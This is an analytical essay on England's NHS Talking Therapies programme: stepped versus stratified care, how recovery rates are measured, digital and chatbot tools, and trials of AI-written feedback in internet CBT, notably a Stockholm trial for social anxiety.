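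Most patients then start low-intensity treatment, which is up to eight half-hour sessions. This is often guided self-help, in which a practitioner helps the patient learn coping skills. Patients who are still unwell afterwards can move up to high-intensity treatment, which is up to 20 one-hour sessions of CBT, counselling or another full therapy. People with severe impairment or certain conditions, such as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), can start with high-intensity treatment.

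A full low-intensity course therefore takes 4 hours, compared with 20 for a full high-intensity one, and each hour costs less in wages. In NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for Anxiety and Depression National workforce census* (2025), which covers the year to March 2024, 80% of qualified wellbeing practitioners were in NHS pay band 5, while 92% of CBT therapists were two bands higher. The programme had the equivalent of 3,240 full-time qualified wellbeing practitioners and about 5,500 high-intensity therapists.

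The pressure on these hours is about to increase. According to NHS England's *Workforce* page, the programme should provide courses of therapy to 915,000 people a year by 2028/29. It completed 674,683 courses in 2025/26, only 0.6% more than the year before, so to meet that target it would have to grow by about 11% a year for three years. At the current average of 8.6 sessions per course, the extra courses would take about two million more sessions a year, and the government also wants more sessions per patient.

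### The economic case for the programme

The year before the launch, the economist Richard Layard, the psychologist David Clark and colleagues argued in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Psychological Therapy* (2007) that the government would recover the cost of the therapy. They estimated that six million people in Britain had depression or an anxiety disorder and that only a quarter were in treatment. They proposed to expand access by hiring about 8,000 more therapists over six years to treat people who would otherwise go untreated.

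For each person treated, they compared the cost of a course with its benefits over the next two years:

1. A course of about ten sessions costs £750. Of those who start, 82% stay with it, and 61% of those recover within four months, so half of all starters recover.
2. Some would have recovered anyway, and some relapse. After allowing for both, treatment gives the average patient 6.5 extra months of good mental health.
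3. People in good mental health are 23 percentage points more likely to have a job than people who are mentally ill. Layard and colleagues counted only 60% of that gap, because a person may be out of work for other reasons too. With fewer sick days added, the average patient works 1.1 months more, which is worth £1,100.
4. Other parts of the NHS save perhaps £300, a figure they call a guess.
5. The extra health is worth 0.11 of a year in full health. At £30,000 a year, the value that NHS appraisals implied at the time, this comes to £3,300.

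The benefits total £4,700, more than six times the therapy's cost of £750. Without the value of the extra health, they still come to £1,400. Each month someone spent on incapacity benefit instead of working also cost the treasury £750. Layard and colleagues expected the government to recover what it spent, possibly within two years and certainly within five.

Their 18% allowance for dropout looks optimistic, since about 31% of patients left treatment before its planned end in the four services that Delgadillo and colleagues studied. The estimated effect on employment was cautious, and two American trials of better mental health treatment found gains at least as large. Recent official figures don't settle how large that effect is, because *The impact of Employment Advisors in NHS Talking Therapies* (2026) compares patients who saw an employment adviser with similar patients who had therapy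 alone, and so tests the adviser rather than the therapy.

The cost disease does not necessarily undermine this argument. Rising wages make a course of therapy more expensive, but they also raise the value of each month of work it makes possible. The treasury's return is less secure, because governments can let benefit payments fall behind wages. If they do, each month a patient spends off benefits saves less relative to the cost of a therapist.

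### What the recovery rate measures

Patients fill in questionnaires at every session. The main one for depression, the PHQ-9, has nine questions and a score from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more suggests clinically significant depression, and a change of at least 6 points is too large to put down to measurement error. A similar questionnaire covers anxiety. The programme calculates three outcomes from the first and last scores:

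- *Recovery* means that a patient was above the clinical threshold at the start and below it at the end.
- *Reliable improvement* means that the scores improved by more than measurement error could explain, wherever they ended up.
- *Reliable recovery* means both.

A patient whose depression score falls from 11 to 9 crosses the threshold, but the change may be noise. One who goes from 24 to 12 has improved a great deal and has not recovered. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance March 2026* (2026) sets out the sums for a month in which 57,590 referrals finished a course, of which 2,448 had started below the threshold:

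| Measure | Calculation | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 28,245 ÷ (57,590 − 2,448) | 51.2% | – |
| Reliable improvement | 39,559 ÷ 57,590 | 68.7% | 68% |
| Reliable recovery | 26,713 ÷ (57,590 − 2,448) | 48.4% | 50% |

NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026) gives a recovery rate of 50.1% for the year, down from 50.5%. Layard and colleagues assumed almost exactly the same rate, but they applied it to everyone who began treatment, while the official rate excludes every referral that ended without a finished course.

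Those referrals are the majority. The programme received 1.81 million referrals in 2025-26, and 1.17 million of them led to the person accessing the service. Completed courses equal 37% of the year's referrals, though the three counts do not follow one group of people. A single month gives a cleaner comparison. According to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance June 2026* (2026), 160,175 referrals ended that month for any reason, 58,029 finished a course, and 26,698 reliably recovered. That is about one reliable recovery for every six referrals that ended. The other five are not all failures, since some people needed a different service and others may have got better while they waited, but nobody measured how those people were at the end. A service that loses its hardest cases early will report a better recovery rate than one that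 keeps them.

The official rate also has no untreated comparison group, because the service is meant to treat everyone suitable who comes forward and its statistics come from their treatment records. People tend to ask for help when they feel worst, so many would score better a few months later without therapy. The official rate includes this natural recovery, which Layard and colleagues subtracted.

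Trials give a better idea of what stepped care adds. Delgadillo and colleagues cite a systematic review in which the odds of recovery were 1.31 times as high under stepped care as under usual care. If 40% recovered under usual care, about 47% would recover under stepped care. This gain is worthwhile for a cheap treatment, but far smaller than "half recover" might suggest.

### Whether more patients should start with full therapy

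Delgadillo and colleagues tested an alternative called stratified care, which tries to identify patients who need intensive treatment at the start. They randomly split 30 practitioners who assessed patients into two groups. Half followed the usual stepped-care rules. The other half used software with a machine-learning model that predicted each patient's chance of recovery, based on symptoms, personality traits, employment status and ethnicity. The software recommended high-intensity treatment for "complex" patients, whose predicted outlook was poor, and for patients with conditions for which guidelines already recommend it. Practitioners discussed the recommendation with the patient before deciding.

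The trial included 951 patients. Among those with clinically significant depression, 52.3% improved reliably and ended below the clinical threshold under stratified care, compared with 45.1% under stepped care. The difference was statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from almost no benefit to a large one. There was no clear difference in anxiety. Patients in the stratified group stayed in treatment longer on average, so their last scores came later and they had more time to get better on their own. Stratified care cost £104.50 more per patient.

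The clear gain from stratified care was among standard cases, 58.3% of whom improved, compared with 48.3% under stepped care. Among complex patients, whom the model was supposed to help most, the figures were 39.4% and 33.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Delgadillo and colleagues suggest that stratified care did better because more of its patients received high-intensity treatment (57%, compared with 29% under stepped care). The trial may therefore be evidence for giving people more therapy, regardless of how they are selected for it.

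Here, patients received more hours of human care when machine learning was used. Whether that is a gain depends on the queue, as in the earlier break-even calculation. If each type of treatment takes the same number of sessions in both groups, and low-intensity sessions last half an hour and high-intensity sessions an hour, the trial's averages imply about 4.2 hours per patient under stepped care and 6.1 under stratified care.

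With 1,000 hours and a long waiting list, a service could treat about 236 people by stepped care, of whom 106 would improve, or 163 by stratified care, of whom 85 would improve. If a fifth of patients would have improved untreated, treatment accounts for about 59 of the improvements under stepped care and 53 under stratified care. That difference is too small to trust, given the assumptions behind it, but it explains why a service with a long queue might keep stepped care even though it is worse for each patient. A service with no queue should choose stratified care if it can afford the £104.50.

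### The counsellors' objection and the programme's case

The National Counselling & Psychotherapy Society (NCPS), which represents more than 18,500 counsellors and psychotherapists, argued in a submission on the NHS's workforce plan that stepped care gives patients too little of a relationship with one person. Moss (2025) introduced the submission to the society's members in *NHS 10 Year Workforce Plan*. When patients move up a step, they often have to change therapist, go through another assessment and wait again. The society wants a single counsellor to give short or long support, depending on the client's needs. It accepts AI for tasks such as triage, administration and matching clients to therapists, but opposes using it to replace the therapist.

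The society has an obvious interest, since it asks the NHS to move money from low-intensity posts to counsellors and to use more than 60,000 accredited practitioners. Some of its evidence is also weak. In NCPS's *Member Survey Report* (2025), nearly 80% of members had supported clients who finished NHS Talking Therapies and still needed help. This is unsurprising, because half of those who finish do not recover, and those who do have little reason to see a private counsellor. The society also cites high dropout from a low-intensity service in Scotland, but that study compared CBT with person-centred therapy, so the dropout doesn't count only against the structured methods the society dislikes. The society has stronger evidence that the choice of therapist explains 5 to 8% of the variation in outcomes, but this supports hiring good practitioners at every level.

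Delgadillo and colleagues' trial offers better support for the complaint. Stepped care is meant to move patients up to more intensive treatment if they do not get better. In the trial's stepped group, only 28 of the 289 patients who started on low-intensity treatment moved up during the study, although fewer than half of the group's depressed patients improved enough to meet the trial's standard. Some of those who did not move up may have declined further treatment or dropped out.

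NHS England defends the programme by citing its results and the range of therapies it offers. Practitioners give evidence-based treatments under weekly supervision and track every patient's progress, which few private counsellors do on this scale. Two thirds of patients who receive a course of treatment improve significantly, and 85% of services offer person-centred counselling for depression. The number of high-intensity staff in therapies other than CBT grew by 88% between 2019 and 2024, contrary to the society's claim that the number of relational therapists is shrinking, though changes in job categories may account for part of the growth. These therapists have a stronger complaint about pay, since 46% of those who are qualified earned less than band 7, compared with 2% of CBT therapists. NHS England agrees that they should all be in band 7 or above.

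### How many hours digital therapies release

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments, has recommended seven digital therapies for adults with depression and anxiety disorders. Most of the depression programmes it assessed are a fixed series of online CBT lessons and exercises, with little or no AI. NICE's *Digitally enabled therapies for adults with depression* (2023) requires a clinician to assess each patient first, including for risk. A trained practitioner or therapist must then support the patient, monitor progress and step up the treatment if symptoms get worse. These conditions rule out unguided programmes, in which patients work alone. Patients can choose another treatment instead.

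Under the provisional recommendation, services may use the programmes while researchers collect more evidence on recovery, relapse, harm, why patients stop and how much staff time the programmes take. NICE reviewed 32 studies, including 14 randomised trials, but found limited evidence for Wysa, an AI-based app, and restricted its use as a treatment for depression to approved research.

NICE's estimates of how much therapist time digital programmes save vary widely. Compared with traditional face-to-face therapy, it estimated that programmes for depression could save about 6,800 hours per 1,000 people, or nearly seven hours per patient. When it used data from current NHS practice, the estimate was 600 hours, or 36 minutes per patient. This is probably because many people with depression already get guided self-help from a wellbeing practitioner in half-hour sessions, which leaves little time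 to save. NICE's estimates from current practice are much higher for conditions that usually go straight to full therapy: almost 2,500 hours per 1,000 people for social anxiety and over 5,000 for PTSD.

A hospital manager who wants to save money can therefore save more at the top step, where treatment takes many expensive hours. Replacing the practitioner at the bottom step would save little and would be close to so-so automation. Programmes in which software delivers most of the therapy, such as one from the company ieso, are meant to save more.

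Digital therapies are still a small part of the service. The health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament that they account for 7% of treatments (Ahmed (2026), in *Mental Health Services*). The programme recorded 488,831 sessions of internet-enabled therapy in 2025-26, 3.9% fewer than the year before. NHS England changed its guidance on recording internet therapy in January 2026, so the last three months of 2025-26 fall under the new rules. Any rise or fall across that date, including this one, may come from the way staff record sessions rather than from a change in the amount of digital treatment.

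Relying on outside companies has already reduced the choice of programmes. NICE's review had found potential benefits in three programmes for depression. NICE removed Beating the Blues from its recommendations in February 2024 because the company had stopped trading, and Deprexis in January 2025 because it was no longer available in the UK. Only Space from Depression remained. Because a practitioner already supports each patient, a service can use booklets and phone calls if a programme becomes unavailable.

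### Chatbots at referral and on the waiting list

AI is most established at intake. Limbic Access and Wysa Digital Referral Assistant are chatbots that collect people's details, symptoms and questionnaire scores when they refer themselves, then pass a summary to a clinician, who still makes the assessment. About 40% of services use Limbic, according to NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025). NICE allowed services to use both tools for three years on condition that the companies collect better evidence. It evaluated them only as tools for gathering information.

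Limbic appears to save 12.7 minutes per assessment, and Wysa's maker reports a saving of 16 to 21 minutes. If Limbic saved 12.7 minutes on each of the 1.17 million referrals that accessed the service in 2025-26, the total would be almost 250,000 hours. However, NICE expects clinicians to spend the time on a better conversation with the same patient, so appointments would not get shorter or more numerous. The tools would therefore augment clinicians' work without directly saving money. They cost £6.59 or less per referral, plus a set-up fee for Wysa, so even a tiny improvement in patients' health would justify the price. However, clinicians warned NICE that a chatbot's summary could omit something important and lead them to the wrong diagnosis.

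Some evidence suggests that chatbots bring in people who would not otherwise have come. *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment*, an independent review for the NHS by Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues, cites a study in which referrals rose by 15% with Limbic and by 6% in the comparison group. The increases were larger among Asian, Black and non-binary people. The reviewers found no usable evidence on the accuracy of the information that the chatbots collect. Unless the number of therapy courses also rises, someone who arrives through a chatbot takes a place that another person would have had. That may still make the service fairer, but the gain is smaller than the rise in referrals implies.

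Claims about what happens after referral need more caution. Rollwage's *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments* is an observational study from Limbic, which sells the tool. FirstWord HealthTech's *Limbic's AI tool improves clinical efficiencies for mental health services* summarises the results from nine services and almost 65,000 patients. Among patients who used the chatbot, 21.9% dropped out and 5.7% had to change treatment, compared with 26.7% and 10.5% of other patients. Better information at assessment could explain both differences, but so could the persistence that patients had already shown by completing the chatbot's questions. The FirstWord article's claim that the tool doubled recovery rates is not credible for patients in general, because 40% of services use Limbic and the national recovery rate has stayed at about 50%.

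A small randomised trial in London tested Wysa's self-help app on people waiting for treatment. The comparison group waited without the app, so this was a fair test of giving people the app while they wait. The researchers screened 2,161 patients and invited 625, of whom 99 consented. They randomised 76, two thirds of them to Wysa, and lost touch with 30. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it.

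Users found the app easy to use and liked having some support, though the limits of its conversation put some off. The trial gives no evidence that Wysa treats depression, but it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Fewer than one in six of those invited agreed to take part, so offering software to everyone on a waiting list may reach far fewer people than are on it. Newer chatbots converse much better than the one in this trial, so its result is weak evidence of what they could do.

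### What happens if software takes the entry-level post

Wellbeing practitioners are the staff whose work most resembles what software can already do, and the programme struggles to keep them. NHS England reports these figures for the year to March 2024:

| | Low-intensity roles | High-intensity roles |
|---|---|---|
| Posts vacant at the end of the year | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| Staff who joined during the year | almost 30% | 13% |
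| Staff who left their post during the year | 21% | 10% |
| Leavers known to have stayed in the programme | 31% | 21% |
| Leavers whose destination is unknown | 49% | 49% |

The 21% includes people who move to another post in the programme, and many practitioners leave because they are promoted. Two years after qualifying, they can apply to train as high-intensity CBT therapists, and the equivalent of 384 full-time practitioners did so during the year. That is more than a tenth of all qualified practitioners, and equal to about a third of the 1,136 trainee CBT therapists then in post. A manager could still take the 21% as a reason to automate the job, since each departure means recruiting and training somebody new.

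Burnout probably contributes as well. NHS Providers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* shows that almost one in three staff feel burnt out because of their work, but this figure covers the whole NHS, and wellbeing practitioners may be more or less burnt out than average. AI might help keep them in the job if it took over the tedious parts. *AI-driven Mental Health Decision Support Enhances Clinician Resilience and Preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) found that Limbic Access lowered clinicians' stress and mental load during assessments, though this too is the company's own research.

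Replacing the practitioners would eventually reduce the number of CBT therapists. If the programme halved the number of practitioners and the same share of those remaining went on to CBT training each year, the courses would lose about 190 entrants a year, equal to 17% of the CBT trainees in post. Practitioners have to qualify and then work for two years before they can apply, so a cut in recruitment would take more than two years to reduce the number of trainees, and longer still to reduce the number of therapists.

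Many CBT trainees already seem to come from other professions, and the programme could recruit more of them that way, or it could pay for practitioner posts mainly as training. Either option would use up some of the money saved by automation. While the programme is far short of 915,000 courses a year, it has good reason to keep its practitioners and use software to treat more people. The risk to the supply of therapists will be greater if funding falls behind wages, or if managers treat software as a substitute for new trainees. The number of trainee practitioners had already fallen by 10% in the year to March 2024, while the number of qualified practitioners rose by 11%.

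## Replacing the therapist's written feedback: the Stockholm trial

In internet-delivered CBT, software already does most of the teaching through online lessons and exercises. In a guided programme, a therapist or trained coach also reads the patient's exercises and writes back, usually about once a week. Writing these replies takes much of the staff time and limits how many patients one therapist can support. A language model can draft a reply in seconds. How much patients would lose if AI wrote the replies depends first on how much the human replies help.

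### What a human guide adds

The evidence is best for depression. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) obtained individual patient records from 39 randomised trials and analysed 8,107 of them. These records made it possible to check whether guidance helps some patients more than others, which is hard to do with published averages. Depression was measured on the PHQ-9, the 27-point questionnaire that NHS Talking Therapies also uses.

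| At the end of treatment | Guided | Unguided |
|---|---|---|
| Points better than a waiting list | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Points better than usual care | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Patients whose symptoms at least halved | 48% | 37% |
| Average share of sessions completed | 76% | 54% |

Guidance adds 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 1.4. Most of this evidence is indirect, because only five trials compared guided programmes with unguided ones. Those trials alone give a difference of 0.6 points, and their interval includes zero. The advantage fell to 0.1 points six months after patients joined the trials and was gone after a year, though only eight trials followed patients for that long.

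Guidance matters more for people who are more depressed, and makes little or no difference to patients with mild symptoms (scores of 5 to 9). The model of Karyotaki and colleagues predicts a gain from guidance of 2.2 points for a single, unemployed woman of 35 with a score of 25, but only 0.2 for an employed man of 55 with a partner and a score of 10. A service short of staff could therefore let patients with mild symptoms work alone and keep its therapists for the rest, which is the reasoning behind stepped care.

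Other conditions show a similar pattern. Linardon, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders*, pooled ten trials that compared guided with unguided self-help and found that guidance improved symptoms by a further 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect. Dropout was the same. Käll, Biliunaite and Andersson (2024), in *Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for affective disorders, anxiety disorders and somatic conditions*, report an effect on depression after childbirth of 0.69 standard deviations with guidance and 0.37 without. For anxiety in people with chronic illnesses, the effects are almost equal, at 0.57 and 0.54. The guided and unguided figures in this paper come from different sets of trials, so part of any gap may reflect different patients.

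Guidance once seemed almost essential. *Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression* cites an early review in which 72% of patients completed a programme with a therapist's guidance, 65% with purely administrative support and 26% with no support. Most of the gain in completion seemed to come from having somebody check on the patient, whether or not that person gave therapeutic advice.

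In a Dutch trial, *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students*, Koelen, Klein and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 801 students with anxiety or depression to an online programme with human guidance, the same programme with computer guidance, or usual care. Counsellors spent about 30 minutes on feedback for each session, while the computer sent automatic messages, mainly to encourage students to continue. Students with a counsellor completed more sessions than those with computer guidance, but their symptoms did not improve faster.

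Neither version did clearly better than usual care by the end of treatment, so the two kinds of guidance may have been equally effective or equally ineffective. The trial recruited between 2019 and 2022, before language models could write a detailed comment on what a student had said.

### Six groups and nine weeks

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) tested that more detailed kind of feedback in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. They recruited 263 adults in Sweden with social anxiety disorder, a persistent fear of being judged or embarrassed by others. They excluded anyone with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide. The programme had nine weekly modules, in which participants learned to question anxious thoughts and gradually faced the situations they feared.

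The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups of 43 to 45 people. Four groups received written feedback about once a week, two of them from AI and two from a human therapist. In each pair, the researchers told one group that AI wrote the feedback and the other that a therapist did. The fifth group took the programme without feedback, and the sixth waited nine weeks for the programme.

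The AI feedback came from OpenAI models, o4 in the first weeks and then GPT-5.1. According to *AI fick patienter med social ångest att må bättre* (Delaryd, 2026), the models' instructions drew on the team's earlier research into therapists' feedback and on the programme's self-help book. A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it went out and never changed one. The human feedback came from 13 therapists, ten of them psychology students in the last semester of their clinical training.

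The main outcome was the Social Phobia Inventory, a questionnaire with scores from 0 to 68, where higher scores mean more anxiety.

| | People assigned | People with a final score | Average at the start | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback (two groups) | 88 | 48 | 39.9 | 28.2 |
| Human feedback (two groups) | 88 | 48 | 40.4 | 24.2 |
| No feedback | 44 | 20 | 39.5 | 24.4 |
| Waiting list | 43 | 37 | 42.7 | 40.0 |

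People who took the programme ended 13.6 points below those who waited, which is a large effect. It may be smaller elsewhere, because the waiting group in Stockholm hardly improved. *Safety and Efficacy of Modular Digital Psychotherapy for Social Anxiety*, a trial of a therapist-free programme that used the same questionnaire, found that scores fell by 12.9 points with treatment and by 7.5 in the control group. In Stockholm, nearly half of the treated participants gave no final score, and they may have done worse than those who did.

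The final averages differ by four points in favour of human feedback. (Stockholm University's *AI or human* (2026) gives the human-feedback group's final average as about 26, probably by subtracting the average improvement of 14.2 points from the starting score.) Part of this gap arises because the people who finished the trial with a human therapist had started out slightly less anxious than those who finished with AI. The difference is 1.15 points in the main analysis, which also uses the weekly scores of people who later dropped out.

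### Why finding no difference does not prove equivalence

Hlynsson and colleagues designed the study as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Their margin was 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.62 points in favour of AI to 5.91 in favour of humans. Because the interval extends beyond 3.32 points in favour of humans, the trial did not establish that AI feedback was non-inferior. The interval also includes zero, so the trial did not show that human feedback was better either.

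A small trial can easily fail to find a difference, because its confidence interval is wide. In this trial the interval extends almost 4.8 points on either side of the estimate, so AI would have failed the test even if the two averages had been identical. To pass, it would have needed to beat the therapists by about 1.5 points.

The researchers had planned to recruit 480 people but stopped early. They estimate that the smaller trial had a 50 to 60% chance of establishing non-inferiority. A rough calculation from the width of the interval gives only 28%, assuming the two kinds of feedback are equally effective. If the dropout rate were the same, a new trial would need about 360 people in each group for an 80% chance. Carlbring's team is planning a larger study.

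Using a Bayesian model with weak starting assumptions, the researchers also estimated a 79% probability that the true difference is within 3.32 points in either direction, a 17% probability that AI is worse by more than that, and a 4% probability that it is better by more. Those are good odds for someone who would otherwise get no treatment for six months, but less attractive for a patient who already has a therapist, given the chance of about one in six of a noticeable loss.

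The trial was registered late. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), dates from April 2026, more than seven months after recruitment began. The Swedish ethics authority had approved the study a year earlier, but readers cannot use the registry to confirm that the margin was fixed before the trial began. Carlbring has also received fees from OpenAI, whose models the trial tested.

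### Whether the feedback helped at all

The group without feedback did as well as the groups with it. Its adjusted final score was 0.96 points lower, where lower is better, with an interval from 6.60 points lower to 4.69 points higher. This makes the comparison between AI and therapist feedback harder to interpret, because similar results could mean that both kinds of feedback help or that neither does. A trial has to show that therapist feedback works before matching it means much.

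In the registered plan, the researchers assumed that guidance would add 0.46 standard deviations, about 5 points, and set the non-inferiority margin at 0.30. AI feedback could therefore have lost almost two thirds of the expected benefit of human feedback and still passed. A stricter margin would be a small fraction of what feedback adds, but testing against it would take a far larger trial.

Feedback may still be useful. Only 20 of the 44 people without it gave a final score, compared with 96 of the 176 who received it, and people who finish a course alone may be unusually determined. The trial also left out severely depressed people, for whom guidance seems to matter most. But a manager who wants to save therapist time could also send no feedback at all, which would be cheaper than using AI.

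Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, compared automated feedback with almost none. They randomly assigned 1,187 Japanese adults to a six-week unguided programme with AI feedback, the same programme without it, or a waiting list. In both programmes, participants recorded a distressing situation and their thoughts about it, then worked out a more balanced view. An animated character responded with sympathy or advice in the AI version and with a neutral "Uh-huh" in the other. Participants did not know which version they had.

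The feedback raised the odds of taking part in any given week by 23%. If half would have taken part without it, about 55% would have with it. Average depression scores did not differ significantly between the three groups after seven weeks or three months later. The extra participation did not measurably help, perhaps because the increase was small and the programme itself was not clearly better than waiting.

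So and colleagues report two more hopeful findings, both from exploratory analyses. Among people who completed at least half of the sessions with AI feedback, the share with clinically significant depression three months later was 15 percentage points lower than on the waiting list. However, the interval almost reaches zero, and people on the waiting list had no sessions to complete, so they weren't selected for persistence. Participants who received a sympathetic message in the first week were also much more likely to keep going, but they had to write something to receive one, so they may already have been more engaged.

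The trial was published in 2026 but used an earlier generation of software. The software used 28,718 records from earlier users to analyse what new users wrote, and much of its advice was about whether they had filled in the form correctly. The trial's result is therefore weak evidence about current language models, which can discuss the content of what a person writes.

### Believing that a person wrote it

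Before treatment, people expected less of AI. Hlynsson and colleagues asked everyone they screened to rate the programme twice, once imagining feedback from a human therapist and once from AI. The human version seemed more credible to 74%, and the AI version to 14%. Of the 263 participants, 49% said they would choose a human, 13% said they would choose AI, and most of the rest had no preference.

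These expectations had no detectable effect on the results. People told that AI was writing to them ended 0.7 points less anxious than people told it was a human, but the interval runs from 5.5 points less anxious to 4.1 points more. The therapeutic alliance, meaning the patient's sense of a bond and shared goals with the therapist, did not differ clearly either. Patients with a stronger alliance tended to improve slightly more afterwards, whoever wrote the feedback.

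The deception was too weak to settle how much it matters whether participants believe a human is writing to them. After treatment, they rated who they thought had written to them, from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). Those who had a human therapist and were told so averaged only 58. Those who had AI feedback but were told it was human averaged 35, so on the whole they suspected AI. Everyone had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them, which probably made them wary.

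Firmer beliefs can strongly affect how people with social anxiety respond to treatment. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a drug trial in which patients who took an antidepressant but thought it was a placebo were less than a third as likely to respond as patients who knew what they were taking. Stockholm University also mentioned AI feedback on its recruitment page, so people who would refuse it had a reason not to volunteer. A health service that made AI feedback standard would have to treat those people too.

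Some participants who received AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well, and that their therapist had chosen the right profession. Carlbring takes this as a sign of how good the replies felt. It also shows that some people valued the replies as coming from a person, and they might have felt differently had they known an AI wrote them. At the end, the researchers offered to tell all participants who had written their feedback, and about one in five wanted to know. A service that tells patients from the start that an AI writes the feedback could not count on this gratitude, and a symptom questionnaire would not measure its loss.

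### Hours saved and hours still needed

Hlynsson and colleagues put the usual cost of individual feedback at about 20 minutes per patient per week, or three hours over the nine weeks. A therapist whose replies come from AI does not save all of that time if a psychologist has to check them. Carlbring describes the number of extra patients a psychologist could help as a question for the next study, so for now the saving has to be calculated from an assumed length of review:

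| Who writes the feedback | Staff minutes per patient each week | Hours per course | Patients per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 20 | 3 | 333 |
| AI, with a 10-minute review | 10 | 1.5 | 667 |
| AI, with a 5-minute review | 5 | 0.75 | 1,333 |
| AI, with a 2-minute review | 2 | 0.3 | 3,333 |

According to ISRCTN, the messages were 200 to 350 words long. Two minutes is enough to read one, but hardly enough to also read the patient's homework and judge whether the reply fits it. The table leaves out the hours staff would still spend assessing new patients and responding to signs of danger. Saving staff time also does not always save money. If a licensed psychologist costs twice as much per hour as a trainee, a 10-minute review by the psychologist costs as much as 20 minutes of the trainee's writing.

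Clinics will be tempted to drop the psychologist's review of AI drafts, since the psychologist in Stockholm never changed a message. Blinded ratings also suggest that AI drafts are usually acceptable. For *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) wrote five fictitious messages from patients with persistent physical symptoms and obtained two replies to each, one from an experienced therapist and one from a language model. The therapists took a median of 18 minutes per reply, close to the figure in Stockholm. Then 54 clinicians rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

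The clinicians rated overall quality almost the same, at 4.00 for AI and 3.96 for therapists. AI scored somewhat higher on empathy (4.31 against 4.08) and slightly lower on helpfulness (3.85 against 3.93). The clinicians correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI ones. Some commented that the AI replies were polished but generic, too empathetic or not challenging enough. That could be a weakness in treating social anxiety, where a patient who has avoided a party may need a push more than sympathy. The model, Llama 3.1, was old by 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the ratings cover only ten replies, and clinicians may rate a reply highly even if it does little to help a patient.

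The absence of corrections in Stockholm is also limited reassurance. If all 88 people in the AI groups had received nine messages each, the psychologist would have approved 792. Even if the psychologist would have caught every mistake, finding no serious errors in 792 messages is compatible with an error rate of about one in 260. At that rate, about 340 of the 90,000 messages that a service would send to 10,000 patients over a course of treatment would contain serious errors.

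Patients reported slightly more negative effects with AI feedback than with human feedback, on average 4.4 compared with 3.7 from a list of 20, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers recorded no serious harm from the treatment, but 11 participants across the trial reported suicidal thoughts in the final questionnaire, although the researchers had screened out people at significant risk. Only 88 people received AI feedback, too few to reveal rare but grave failures.

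Whether AI feedback is worth using despite these doubts depends on what the service does with the time it saves. The wait for treatment in Sweden is more than six months, according to ISRCTN. Suppose that treatment with human feedback improves scores by 13.6 points, and that treatment with AI feedback improves them by 5.9 points less, the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. With a 5-minute review, a service could treat four times as many people in the same hours, each gaining 7.7 points, so the total benefit would more than double. If the service instead cut three quarters of its hours and treated the same number of people, its patients could lose up to 43% of the benefit. A service that uses the time to treat more people could reasonably start before a larger trial reports, if it watches for harm, but one that cuts hours should wait.

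Either service would also have to consider how it trains its therapists. Ten of the 13 people who wrote the human feedback in Stockholm were students close to qualifying, and replying to a patient's homework is clinical work they can manage at that stage. If AI writes the replies and licensed psychologists check them, students lose that practice. The service will still need people who can recognise when a fluent reply is wrong for the patient, and it would have to find another way to teach them.

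## Programmes in which software delivers most of the therapy

In the Stockholm trial, AI took over only the written comments. In other programmes, patients spend most of their treatment in conversation with software, while clinicians assess them and watch for danger. This could free many more of the clinicians' hours, but most trials have compared such software with no treatment. A programme that beats a waiting list may well be worth giving to people who would otherwise wait, but it needs to be compared with a therapist before anyone can judge whether it suits people who would otherwise have seen one.

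### Compared with matched NHS patients

The company ieso provides typed therapy with human therapists to patients of NHS Talking Therapies. It has also built an app for generalised anxiety disorder, which is persistent worry that is hard to control. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that gave the app to 299 adults for up to nine weeks. The app's software interprets what people type and mostly replies with text that clinicians wrote in advance, so it is closer to an interactive course than to ChatGPT. Participants used the app for a median of six hours.

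Clinicians spent an average of 97 minutes, or 1.6 hours, in appointments with each participant. About 66 of those minutes went on an assessment before the programme, 25 on discharge appointments and 5 on appointments during treatment. Palmer and colleagues calculate that this is as little as one-eighth of the usual clinician time, based on a global average of about 15 appointments. An NHS course for this condition takes about eight appointments of 45 to 60 minutes, so in England the programme uses about a quarter of the usual time. The 1.6 hours exclude the phone calls that research coordinators made to every participant once a fortnight. If each person had four calls of 15 minutes, the total would be 2.6 hours.

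Palmer and colleagues compared the app's users with past NHS patients who had waited for treatment, had face-to-face CBT or had typed CBT. They did not randomly assign people to the app or to a therapist. Instead, they chose the past patients by propensity matching, which uses a statistical model to estimate from a few characteristics how likely each person is to be in the treated group rather than the comparison group. Researchers then pair each treated person with the person in the comparison group whose estimate is closest. The characteristics here were anxiety, depression, age and whether the person had a long-term physical illness.

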